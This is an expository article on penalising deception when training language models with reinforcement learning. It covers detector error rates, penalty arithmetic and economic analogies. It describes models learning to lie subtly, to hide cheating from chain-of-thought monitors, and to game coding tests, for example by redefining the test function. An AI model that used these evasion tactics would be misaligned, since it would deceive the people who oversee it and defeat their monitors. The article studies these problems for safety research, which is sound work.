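# Penalising deception in reinforcement learning when deception is rewarded

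## The setting: a reward that favours deceiving and a penalty that discourages it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring what it writes and making high-scoring outputs more likely. The score usually measures an outcome, such as whether a program passed its tests or a customer agreed to buy. If false or misleading outputs achieve that outcome more often than honest ones, training pushes the model towards deception. Developers can discourage this by adding a detector that estimates how likely each output is to be deceptive, and subtracting points when the estimate is high. The model can avoid this penalty either by becoming honest or by deceiving in ways the detector misses.

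In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), one model plays the seller of a house and another plays a buyer. The task uses five facts about the house: it has a garage and a basement, but it is small, has no backyard and stands in a noisy neighbourhood. The buyer wants some of these features and not others, asks questions, and decides whether to come to a viewing. At each of up to ten turns, the seller can tell the truth about each fact, lie about it or leave it out, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations per turn.

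Suppose that the seller earns one point if the buyer agrees to the viewing and nothing otherwise. An honest seller can earn the point from a buyer who wants a garage and a basement, but not from one who wants a quiet street and a backyard, because that buyer doesn't want the house as it is. A seller who calls the area peaceful and invents a backyard earns the point if the buyer believes it. In the formal model of Abdulhai and colleagues, the buyer nearly always does, because they assume a listener who takes any stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. The reward can encourage lying without mentioning it, because the point depends on the buyer's decision, and a false belief can lead to that decision as well as a true one.

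Some evidence suggests that models trained on outcomes of this kind drift towards deceiving. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Success and deception rose together, as the house example would lead one to expect, but this does not show that the deception caused the sales.

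### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, the seller model is called a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output given the conversation so far. A *rollout* is one complete output, or one whole conversation, that the training program samples from the policy and scores, and the score is the *reward*. In the house task, the rollout has to be the whole conversation because the buyer decides only at the end. If the buyer agrees to a viewing, a lie in the second turn and a pleasantry in the ninth both get credit for it.

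Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training a model on rewards. It samples several rollouts from the same prompt, compares each reward with the group's average, and usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. For example, in eight conversations with the buyer who wants quiet, the seller might be honest in six and earn 0, and lie in two and earn 1. The average is 0.25, so the two deceptive conversations receive a score of about +1.73 and the six honest ones about −0.58. The update then makes the words in the deceptive conversations more likely and the words in the honest ones less likely, so perhaps three of the next eight will contain a lie. This can happen without any plan to deceive, as long as the model sometimes lies by chance and the lies earn high rewards. If no sampled conversation contains a lie, GRPO has no lie to reinforce,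 and if all eight earn the same reward, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) samples 16 outputs for each of 16 prompts at every step, and trains for 200 or 400 steps.

Most training of this kind also includes *KL regularization*, a charge for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, which is normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, write the quantity to maximise as

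J(y, x) = R(y, x) − β · KL( π(y|x) ‖ π₀(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, R the reward, π the policy and π₀ the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price per unit of distance. A simplified case gives a feel for the size of the charge. Suppose the seller has only two possible answers about the noise, the reference model lies 1% of the time, and the policy has come to lie 99% of the time. The divergence is then about 4.5. At β = 0.1, the default value in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, this costs 0.45 points, or nearly half of what the lie earns. At β = 0.0001 it costs next to nothing. Developers use the charge mainly to keep outputs fluent, but when the reference model is mostly honest it also acts as a brake on learning to lie.

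### Detectors and their two kinds of error

A *detector* is anything that scores outputs for deception. The two main types are probes and judges. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces each word. Cundy and Gleave's probe is a logistic regression on the activations of one middle layer at the last position of the response. They trained it on 5% of their examples, for which they knew which responses were deceptive. A *judge* is a language model that reads the output and grades it. Wong and colleagues' judge reads a description of the task and a general account of the bad behaviour to look for, then gives a score from 0 to 10. A judge's accuracy also depends heavily on what other information it is given. Without the information that the street is noisy, a judge is unlikely to distinguish a lie about the street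 from a frank answer, so Abdulhai and colleagues give their judge the true facts about the house.

Both types of detector give each output a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the developer picks. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of deceptive outputs that the detector flags. The *false alarm rate*, f, is the share of honest outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Wong and colleagues set the threshold so that f is 5% on a validation set.

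Suppose that d is 90% and f is 5%, and that 200 of 1,000 conversations are deceptive. The detector catches 180 of the deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 honest ones. If training then reduces deception to 20 conversations in 1,000, the same detector flags 18 deceptive conversations and 49 honest ones, so most of its flags are now mistakes even though d and f have not changed.

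### Lying, deceiving and being wrong

A statement is false if it doesn't match the world, but whether it is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement S that differs from one's belief B, with the intent that the receiver take S to be true. If the seller's notes wrongly list a garage and the seller passes this on, its statement is false but honest. A liar can also say something true by luck, if the belief the liar contradicts was itself mistaken.

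All this assumes that we can tell what a model believes. Ren and colleagues infer belief from consistency, without settling whether models believe things in the human sense. They ask the model about the same point three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and treat a stable answer as the belief. If the answers conflict, they record no belief and therefore no lie. They build intent into the scenarios, in which somebody could plausibly act on the false statement, rather than testing for it. In experiments of this type, a "lie" is a statement that contradicts the answers the model gives when nothing is at stake.

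Deception includes more than lying. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a buyer who asks whether a noisy house is quiet. The seller can say frankly that the area is lively, mention "the occasional car" as part of the neighbourhood's charm, change the subject to the local park and shops, praise the bakery five minutes away without mentioning noise, or call the area "peaceful, tranquil". Only the last answer is a plain lie, but several of the others could leave the buyer with the same false belief. Philosophers disagree about how much of this counts as deception. The old dictionary definition, causing someone to believe what is false, includes innocent mistakes, so many writers also require intent. Others extend the word to letting a person keep a false belief that one could have corrected.

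The truth of individual sentences is a poor guide to whether a speaker is deceiving. A seller may truthfully mention a house's many bathrooms, and the buyer may wrongly infer that it has many bedrooms. Or the seller may falsely call a small house big, and the buyer, who cares only about bedrooms, may correctly infer that it has plenty. For reasons like these, *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) measures deception by its effect on the listener. Under its definition, a speaker deceives if the listener's expected reward is lower than it would have been had they skipped the conversation and acted on their prior beliefs. This covers misleading truths, but it also counts harmful honest mistakes as deception, and Ren and colleagues wanted to keep the two separate.

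Most training experiments use a narrower definition that a program can check. Cundy and Gleave call a response deceptive if the preceding context directly contradicts it. This removes nearly all ambiguity, but a model that learned to mislead by omission would count as honest. Work on the AI company Anthropic's Alignment Science blog defines deception as a model "stating something it privately knows to be false when pressured". It distinguishes this from hallucination, which is making claims that a given source doesn't support, and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's stated belief. Anthropic's definition of deception is close to Ren and colleagues' definition of lying.

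### The combined reward and the possible outcomes

The *honesty penalty* enters training by subtraction. In its simplest form the model receives

total reward = R − λs

where R is the *task reward*, s is the detector's score, usually between 0 and 1, and the *penalty weight* λ sets how many points a full score costs. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, use exactly this form for a coding model, with R equal to 1 if the program passes the tests that the model can see and 0 if it doesn't. Developers can also turn s into a yes-or-no flag, so that the charge is either λ or nothing.

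With a yes-or-no flag and λ = 2, the seller who faces the buyer in search of quiet can end up in four places.

| Outcome | What the seller does | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Admits that the area is noisy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged deception | Calls it peaceful; the detector flags it | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Unflagged deception | Misleads the buyer; the detector misses it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
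| Vagueness or abstention | Changes the subject or declines to answer | 0 or 1 | usually 0 | 0 or 1 |

Unflagged deception earns the highest total. Cundy and Gleave's design has the same structure, with a truthful response worth 1, a flagged lie −1 and an unflagged lie 2. These values follow from the formula if the truth earns 1, a lie earns 2 and λ is 3. They acknowledge that the incentive to lie remains, since the best possible policy still deceives whenever the detector will miss it. The penalty lowers the average return on lying, and d, f and λ together determine whether that average falls below the return on honesty.

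The table omits false alarms. An honest seller whom the detector wrongly flags gets 0 − 2 = −2, which is worse than the flagged liar's −1, because the liar still gets the reward for the viewing. Cundy and Gleave avoid this by sending flagged responses to a careful reviewer, who recognises the honest ones and restores their reward. If a developer subtracts the raw score instead, nothing corrects the false alarms.

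Vague answers are the hardest outcome to classify. If a buyer asks about noise, a seller that says it can't comment on the noise has abstained, and the buyer knows to ask elsewhere. A seller that praises the bakery instead may be deceiving by omission. Scoring rules often don't distinguish between the two. Ren and colleagues' benchmark records evasive answers separately, but its headline honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score.

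Honesty and unflagged deception also look alike during training, since both produce few flags and a low average penalty. An experimenter needs another way to check the truth to tell them apart. Cundy and Gleave had GPT-4o grade the final model's responses, and its grades agreed with human labels 91% of the time. There may be no such check for real sales conversations, which is partly why experiments use tasks where the truth is known.

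### The tasks behind the evidence

In the simplest task, the model answers questions about a known context. DolusChat, Cundy and Gleave's dataset of about 65,000 examples, includes one in which an app's assistant has a log of a faulty filter recommending age-inappropriate content to minors. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. One response reports the incident and the other denies it. Sales dialogue, as in the house task, is more natural but harder to score.

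Wong and colleagues contribute two tasks in which deception is harder to distinguish from error. In a medical chat, a patient suggests a diagnosis that is right half of the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the patient is wrong. A model that always agrees with the patient averages 0.75, so one that ignored the patient's suggestion would have to be right about three-quarters of the time to do as well. In the other task, the model writes short biographies of historical figures and earns points for the number of facts, the share of them that are true and overall quality. Inventing details raises the number of facts but lowers the share that are true. Whether these details are lies depends on whether the model represents them as false, and it may have no settled belief about many of them.

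Much of the most detailed evidence comes from coding tasks, where the model has to write a program that passes a set of tests and can cheat to do so. In Wong and colleagues' version, passing earns 3 points, and the model can pass by redefining the function that runs the tests. Jiang and colleagues count as cheating any bypass of the evaluation, including altering tests, copying expected outputs into the program, and treating the visible examples as special cases. Hidden tests help show whether the program really works, an independent check that a sales conversation lacks.

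These shortcuts are a stand-in for deception. They differ from lying to a person because they fool a test program, which has no beliefs, and because the model often makes no statement that could be compared with what it believes. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the prompts permitted the shortcuts, and one stated that printing the expected outputs counted as success. Under a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. They define a shortcut as a departure from what the task's designer wanted, so a model can take one while doing what its prompt allows. In Wong and colleagues' tasks, the cheating emerged without such permission, which makes them the closer analogy.

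Coding experiments have the same reward structure as the seller's, so they can show how a policy responds when cheating is rewarded and an imperfect detector penalises it. They are weaker evidence about whether a model that stops cheating has become more truthful with people. Chat models have usually already been trained not to lie to users, and that habit may persist despite the reward, unlike a habit of writing proper tests. The difference between cheating in code and lying to people is smaller when the code carries a message for a reader, as when a program that has disabled its tests prints "All tests passed!"

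## The view that a large enough expected penalty makes honesty pay

A lie that the detector misses earns more reward than the truth, however large the penalty λ is. On the optimistic view, training should still make the policy honest, because the detector will flag some of its lies, and if λ is large enough, lying will earn less than honesty on average.

The idea comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Criminals, on this account, have the same basic motivation as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. If an offence brings income Y, and the offender has a probability p of conviction and a fine F, the expected utility is

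pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where U converts money into utility. For someone who cares only about average income, this reduces to Y − pF.

Becker denied that the theory required perfect knowledge or very fast calculation. Reinforcement learning requires even less of the model, because the training program weighs rewards against penalties, and the model needs no information that a detector exists. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes training with the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which a behaviour spreads as long as it earns more reward than the average. A behaviour that earns more than all the others eventually takes over, provided the model shows it at least occasionally at the start.

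A sanction that doesn't change the model's weights has no such effect. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), language-model agents could read the sanctions against them but kept acting on the same prompts and profiles. One agent, Anchor, whose profile instructed it to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept committing crimes. The optimistic view concerns penalties that change the policy, so this result doesn't count against it.

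### The condition for a trained policy

Suppose that an honest answer earns a task reward of H and a lie earns H + G, so that G is the gain from lying. With detection rate d, false alarm rate f and a charge of λ per flag, the average rewards are

honest answer: H − fλ

lie: H + G − dλ

and honesty earns more when

(d − f)λ > G.

For the house seller with G = 1, H = 0, d = 0.6, f = 0.05 and λ = 2, honesty earns −0.05 × 2 = −0.1 on average and lying earns 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2, so honesty does better by 0.1. The smallest sufficient penalty is 1/0.55, or about 1.82. At λ = 1.5, lying would do better by 0.175.

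A penalty equal to the gain from deception (λ = G) is never enough, since even with a perfect detector, honesty and deception would earn the same reward. If the detector flags honest answers as often as lies, no penalty works, however large.

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) derives the same condition for courts that make mistakes. A person offends if the gain exceeds (1 − ε_A − ε_C)pF, where p is now the probability of detection, ε_A the chance that the court then acquits a guilty person and ε_C the chance that it convicts an innocent one. With d = p(1 − ε_A) and f = pε_C, this is the condition above. Hochberg's model of training also yields a condition of this form, for a fine charged on top of the lost reward. In one example, where the monitor rarely detects the cheating, the fine has to exceed 8.7 times the reward.

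An experiment by Wong and colleagues gives the arithmetic some support. They built artificial monitors for their coding task by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, so the errors had no pattern to exploit. With a 90% accurate monitor, they calculated an average reward of 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem, based on the model solving about 35% of problems when cheating began to spread. A penalty of 3 points reproduces both figures if every program compiles. Cheating then gains 1.95 points before penalties but raises the expected penalty by (0.9 − 0.1) × 3 = 2.4, so an honest attempt should earn more on average. The trained models' performance was consistent with these expected values. Real probes and judges of similar or better initial accuracy did worse, which suggests that the condition works best when a policy can't learn to avoid detection.

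### Certainty and severity

The condition lets a developer make up for a weak detector with a heavy penalty. Criminal law has a similar trade-off between catching more offenders and punishing them more. Becker showed that, in his model, certainty of punishment deters more than severity only when offenders like risk, although people with judicial experience at the time commonly said it was true in general. Offenders who dislike risk respond more to severity. Those who are indifferent to risk respond only to the product pF, so a 1-in-10 chance of a $1,000 fine deters them as much as a certain fine of $100.

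Detection requires police and courts, whereas raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest way to achieve a given level of deterrence is therefore to catch very few of them and fine them enormously. Becker noted that judges and juries might refuse to convict if punishments were very high. Polinsky and Shavell add that nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth, and that large, rare fines harm people who dislike risk.

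These limits don't seem to apply to a language model. Training for the highest average reward makes it indifferent to risk in Becker's sense, and it has no wealth to exhaust. A developer can raise λ by changing one number, while raising d may take more labelled data or a more expensive judge. So in theory, the case for large, rare penalties is stronger in training than in criminal law.

False alarms weaken this view a little. If the detection rate d falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the penalty λ rises from 2 to 4, the expected penalty for a lie is still 1.2, but the expected penalty for an honest answer doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Honesty and lying then tie at −0.2, so the penalty must more than double to offset a halved detection rate.

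GRPO's normalisation is a more serious problem. Consider a group of 16 answers, eight honest and eight deceptive, with a gain from lying of G = 1, a detection probability of d = 0.01, no false alarms and a penalty of λ = 200. The expected penalty for a lie is 2, twice the gain, so training should favour honesty. But the detector flags at least one of the eight lies in only about 8% of such groups. In the other 92%, each lie scores +1 after normalisation and each honest answer −1. When the detector flags one lie, that lie scores about −3.9 and the other seven about +0.27 each. The lies' scores then add up to about −2, compared with +8 in a group without a flag, so training makes lying more common on average. Raising λ to 2,000 would hardly help, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that grows with the penalty.

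Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the general form of this effect. If a developer combines the reward and the penalty before normalising, the penalty's effective weight is λ × σ_C/σ_S, where σ_C is the standard deviation of the penalised quantity within the group and σ_S is that of the combined score. As λ grows, σ_S also grows, so the effective weight levels off. They recommend normalising the reward and the penalty separately before combining them, which preserves the weights the developer chose.

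### Small lies and large lies

A penalty that fails to make the policy honest can still affect which lies it tells. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that if the punishment is the same for stealing $5 as for stealing $5,000, a thief has no reason to take the smaller sum. Economists use the term *marginal deterrence* for discouraging people who will offend anyway from committing worse offences.

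Suppose the seller can understate the noise, which gains 0.6 on average, or invent a backyard, which gains 1. The detector flags either lie with probability 0.6 and an honest answer with probability f = 0.05, and the penalty for any flag is 1. The average net gain is then −0.05 for honesty, 0 for the small lie and 0.4 for the large one, so the policy learns to invent the backyard. If the penalty is instead 0.5 for the small lie and 1.5 for the large one, their net gains become 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy switches to understating the noise. A flat penalty of 2 would make honesty the best of the three options.

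The graded penalty makes the small lie more attractive than it was under the flat penalty of 1, which could lead a policy to lie when it would otherwise have been honest. Polinsky and Shavell identify the same conflict in law, where penalties that rise steeply enough to discourage the worst offences may be too low to prevent minor ones. The problem matters most when G varies between prompts, since a single λ may be large enough for most buyers but too small for one whose decision depends on a backyard.

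Subtracting the detector's raw score instead of a fixed amount doesn't necessarily solve this, because the score reflects how likely deception is, not how much harm it does. An obvious lie about the colour of the front door could incur a larger penalty than a subtle one about flooding.

### Letting the penalty adjust itself

A developer who doesn't know G can't calculate the right λ in advance. *Constrained optimisation* avoids the calculation. The developer sets a limit b on the share of outputs that may violate a rule, and the training program adjusts λ after each batch:

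new λ = max(0, old λ + η(C − b))

Here C is the measured share of violations and η is the step size. The penalty rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they drop below it. In the seller's example, if the reward for a viewing doubled, so that G rose from 1 to 2, the minimum penalty would become 3.64. A fixed penalty of 2 would then be too small, while an adaptive one would rise past the new minimum.

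*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models, gives a practical reason for using this method, which is that a fixed penalty makes the balance between reward and safety sensitive to a hand-chosen weight. There is also a mathematical difference. At exactly λ = 1.82, the seller earns the same from lying as from honesty, so it does equally well by lying always, never or 2% of the time. It should always lie if λ is slightly lower and never lie if λ is slightly higher, so no fixed λ makes lying 2% of the time better than every other policy. More generally, *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) points out that fixing λ, even at its optimal value, doesn't reproduce the constrained problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of the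 rewards produces the desired policy. It shows that standard methods for adjusting λ can fail there too, and solves the problem by giving the policy the current value of λ as an input.

Girgis and colleagues tested an adaptive penalty on a driving model, with a target of 99% compliance for each of three rules. In ordinary driving scenarios, the model stayed within the drivable area 78.9% of the time before reinforcement learning and 92.8% afterwards. The method missed its target but did much better than four versions with fixed, hand-chosen weights, which scored between 62.5% and 76.5%. However, the simulator could check exactly whether the car had left the road, while a lie detector can't check exactly whether a model is lying.

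This difference affects how a developer should set the limit. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, even a perfectly honest policy would exceed a 1% limit on flags, and λ would rise indefinitely. To allow 2% deception with d = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the limit on flags has to be 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.1%. The policy may also use whatever allowance it gets. In a grid-world experiment by Girgis and colleagues with a 1% limit on stepping into lava, the adjusted penalties let violations rise towards the limit. And if a policy learns to lie without being flagged, C falls and the program lowers λ.

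### Who holds the view, and on what conditions

Researchers who defend versions of this view for AI training usually add conditions besides the size of the penalty. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit where Cundy and Gleave did their work, concludes in *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) that training with a lie detector "could work, if designed carefully". It recommends a detection rate above 90%, substantial KL regularization towards an honest model, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, so the model has less chance to discover new kinds of lie by trial and error.

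The first of these conditions is much stricter than the formula requires. Cundy and Gleave set G to 1 and λ to 3, and their reviewer cancels false alarms, so honesty should earn more expected reward than lying at any detection rate above one third. The margin between one third and 90% allows for what the formula omits, mainly that the policy can shift towards lies that are detected less often than average.

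Abdulhai and colleagues are more optimistic, and call it promising to include a measure of deception in reinforcement learning. Such training cut deception in the house task by 77.6% compared with a standard instruction-tuned model, without much loss of task performance. But their measure relies on knowing the true facts about the house.

Hochberg accepts that a large enough penalty can work, but only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest behaviour. Hochberg also warns that a developer can't tell whether it does from the training monitor's flags alone. According to Hochberg, OpenAI is expanding its graders to judge how a model completed a task, which may lower the reward for misbehaviour the graders detect, but it leaves rewards unchanged for outputs that its separate misalignment monitors flag.

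### The tax on honest answers

Critics can object that a large penalty also punishes honest answers when there are false alarms. Stigler made the same objection to convicting innocent people, which he said encourages crime by reducing the difference in punishment between offending and obeying. The condition already accounts for this by subtracting f from d. How much false alarms matter depends on the detector, as these values for G = 1 show.

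| Detection rate d | False alarm rate f | λ at which honesty and lying tie | Average cost to an honest answer at that λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 | 1 |

The average penalty on honest answers is small with a good detector, but with a poor one it can be as large as the gain from lying. For a given λ, the advantage of honesty over lying depends only on d − f, so lowering the detector's threshold strengthens the incentive to be honest whenever it raises d by more than f. Moving from d = 0.6 and f = 0.05 to d = 0.75 and f = 0.12 would therefore strengthen the incentive, even though it more than doubles the false alarms.

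If the policy can only lie or tell the truth, the tax does no harm as long as honesty still earns more than lying. The tax matters more when the policy can refuse to answer. In the example with λ = 2, an honest answer earns −0.1 on average, while a refusal that the detector never flags earns 0. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same effect in law, where mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in a legitimate activity, and mention subsidising participation as a remedy. A developer could likewise add a bonus of 0.1 for every substantive answer. Honest answers and lies would both receive it, so it would offset the tax without changing the choice between them.

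A low average rate of false alarms can also hide a high rate on particular questions. Suppose f is 5% overall but 40% for honest answers about noise, perhaps because they resemble the lies in the detector's training data. For those questions, (0.6 − 0.4) × 2 is 0.4, which is less than the gain of 1, so the policy earns more reward by lying. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms on the questions where lying is rewarded, since a low rate on ordinary conversation may not hold for them.

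## The view that penalties teach models to deceive undetected

Detectors catch some forms of deception more easily than others. The house seller can call a noisy street quiet, or it can answer a question about noise with true remarks that leave the wrong impression. A detector may flag the first answer far more often than the second. Because the penalty leaves the gain from deceiving in place, pessimists about honesty penalties expect training to produce *evasion*, which is continued deception in a form that the detector flags less often.

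Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made the general argument in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned ones that are harder to detect. Byrnes (2026) quotes the passage in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and agrees with it completely for the ordinary training of language models.

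### The choice among lies

The break-even condition has to hold separately for each kind of lie. If a lie of kind i gains Gᵢ and the detector flags it at rate dᵢ, honesty is the best policy only when

(dᵢ − f)λ > Gᵢ for every kind of lie i that the policy can produce.

Suppose again that G = 1, λ = 2 and f = 0.05, with a detector that flags 60% of lies. An honest answer then earns 0.1 more than the average lie. But suppose half the lies are blunt and half are subtle, and the detector flags 90% of the blunt ones and 30% of the subtle ones. An honest answer earns −0.1, a blunt lie −0.8 and a subtle lie 0.4, which is 0.5 more than an honest answer. To deter subtle lies, λ must be above 1/(0.3 − 0.05) = 4.

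No penalty weight λ deters a lie that the detector flags as often as the truth, and if it flags the lie less often, raising λ increases the lie's advantage over honesty. A lie with a detection rate of 2% earns 1 + 0.03λ more reward than honesty, which is 1.06 at λ = 2 and 1.6 at λ = 20.

The average detection rate is also misleading because it changes during training. Suppose that 80% of the seller's answers are honest at the start, 19% are blunt lies and 1% are subtle lies. The detector then catches 87% of all lies, and the condition for the average lie holds comfortably, since (0.87 − 0.05) × 2 = 1.64. Hochberg models training with the replicator equation, under which each share grows in proportion to e^(reward × time). The table tracks the shares of the three kinds of answer, with time in arbitrary units. Its last column gives the deception rate that a developer would infer from the flags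 by assuming that the detector still catches 87% of lies.

| Time | Honest | Blunt lies | Subtle lies | Outputs flagged | Inferred deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 3 | 92% | 3% | 5% | 9% | 4% |
| 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 21% | 20% |
| 15 | 4% | 0% | 96% | 29% | 29% |

Training seems to succeed at first, because blunt lies disappear faster than subtle ones spread. By time 10 the detector flags as many outputs as it did at the start, although the policy now lies more than three times as often. The developer could at least tell from the rising flag rate that something had gone wrong. But if the detector flagged only 5% of subtle lies, the flag rate would settle at 5%, the same as for an honest policy.

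### Goodhart's law and the cost of evasion

The table shows an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people start to aim at it. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, states the law in terms of probability. Someone who cares about property A notices that A is likely whenever B is true and optimises for B, but often finds that A is no more common than before. In the seller's case, A is honesty and B is getting past the detector. The share of unflagged answers that are honest falls from 97% at the start to 6% by time 15.

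The calculation assumes that a subtle lie sells the house as well as a blunt one. A lie that is harder to detect may also be less persuasive, so evading detection may reduce the policy's task reward. Economists who study crime have analysed similar trade-offs. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, modelled offenders who can act to reduce their chance of being caught and fined. Malik concluded that because avoidance is costly, it isn't necessarily best to set fines as high as possible, which qualifies Becker's case for rare, enormous fines. Parker (2007), in *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties*, adds that individuals who avoid detection also lose opportunities for productive activity, and that these losses are difficult to observe directly.

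Malik's result concerns the best level of fines, and doesn't imply that larger fines cause more crime. A larger penalty can still backfire on a developer who relies on the detector's flags. Suppose a subtle lie works on only half of the buyers, so that it gains 0.5 where a blunt lie gains 1. With the same detection rates as before, the blunt lie earns the most if λ is below 0.83, the subtle lie earns the most between 0.83 and 2, and honesty earns the most above 2. A developer who raises λ from 0.5 to 1 gets as many lies as before, but the detector catches 30% of them instead of 90%. The less reward the model loses by lying subtly, the wider this range becomes. If the subtle lie works on every buyer, the upper end moves from 2 to 4.

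### Experiments that penalise a model's reasoning

The best-known experiment behind the pessimistic view concerns *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks in which it could cheat, for instance by making the tests pass without writing a working program. A second model read this reasoning, and the researchers subtracted reward when it found evidence of cheating. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises the result, the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

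The choice among lies predicts this outcome, because cheating still earned the task reward and the policy could keep cheating and avoid the penalty by changing what it wrote. But the experiment's design made avoiding the penalty especially easy. In a comment discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Josh Levy points out that the monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, such as its edits to the code. Levy argues that if the monitor had seen both, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about penalties on reasoning than about penalties on answers that a detector can check against known facts.

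*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) examines detectors that read only the final output. According to Wong and colleagues, it shows that these detectors may lead to obfuscated reasoning too. GRPO could cause this because it raises or lowers the probability of every word in a rollout, including the reasoning. Suppose the detector flags 60% of deceptive answers when the seller's reasoning openly mentions misleading the buyer, and 30% of other deceptive answers. At λ = 2, answers with open reasoning lose 0.6 points more on average than the others, so training will make open reasoning rarer even though the detector never reads it.

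### The loss of an independent test

A more serious objection than evasion is that training with a penalty may make the remaining deception harder to measure. If developers could still measure it reliably, they could check how much remained after training and start again if there was too much. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train on a model's final output and never on tools that analyse how the model arrived at it. Developers rely on those tools to detect misbehaviour, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them.

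Mowshowitz's rule forbids penalties based on probes or on judges that read the reasoning, but allows a judge that reads only the answer. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, John Wentworth objects even to penalising bad outputs, because doing so also rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find.

MacDermott's worked example shows what a developer gains by keeping a detector out of training. A developer has 100 ideas for training a model, 10 of which would produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains models without using the test and then discards those that fail, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models remain, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises models during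 training for failing the test, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to its weights to pass, training is likely to make that change in the 81 misaligned models that would have failed. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls back to about 10%.

MacDermott acknowledges that only the 50% follows mathematically. The 10% is an intuition about how training would go, and it assumes that the test is easy to circumvent. Holding the test back also helps less when aligned models are rare and the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, and that some are more useful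 in training and others in reserve.

AI developers have partly adopted the advice for written reasoning. In a 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, recommends that, all else equal, companies prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice". According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), the leading developers avoid putting direct pressure on the style or content of reasoning during reinforcement learning.

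Following the advice has proved difficult. Redwood Research reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* that technical errors exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal, and that one error went unnoticed for a long time. The reasoning of the earlier Opus 4 was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

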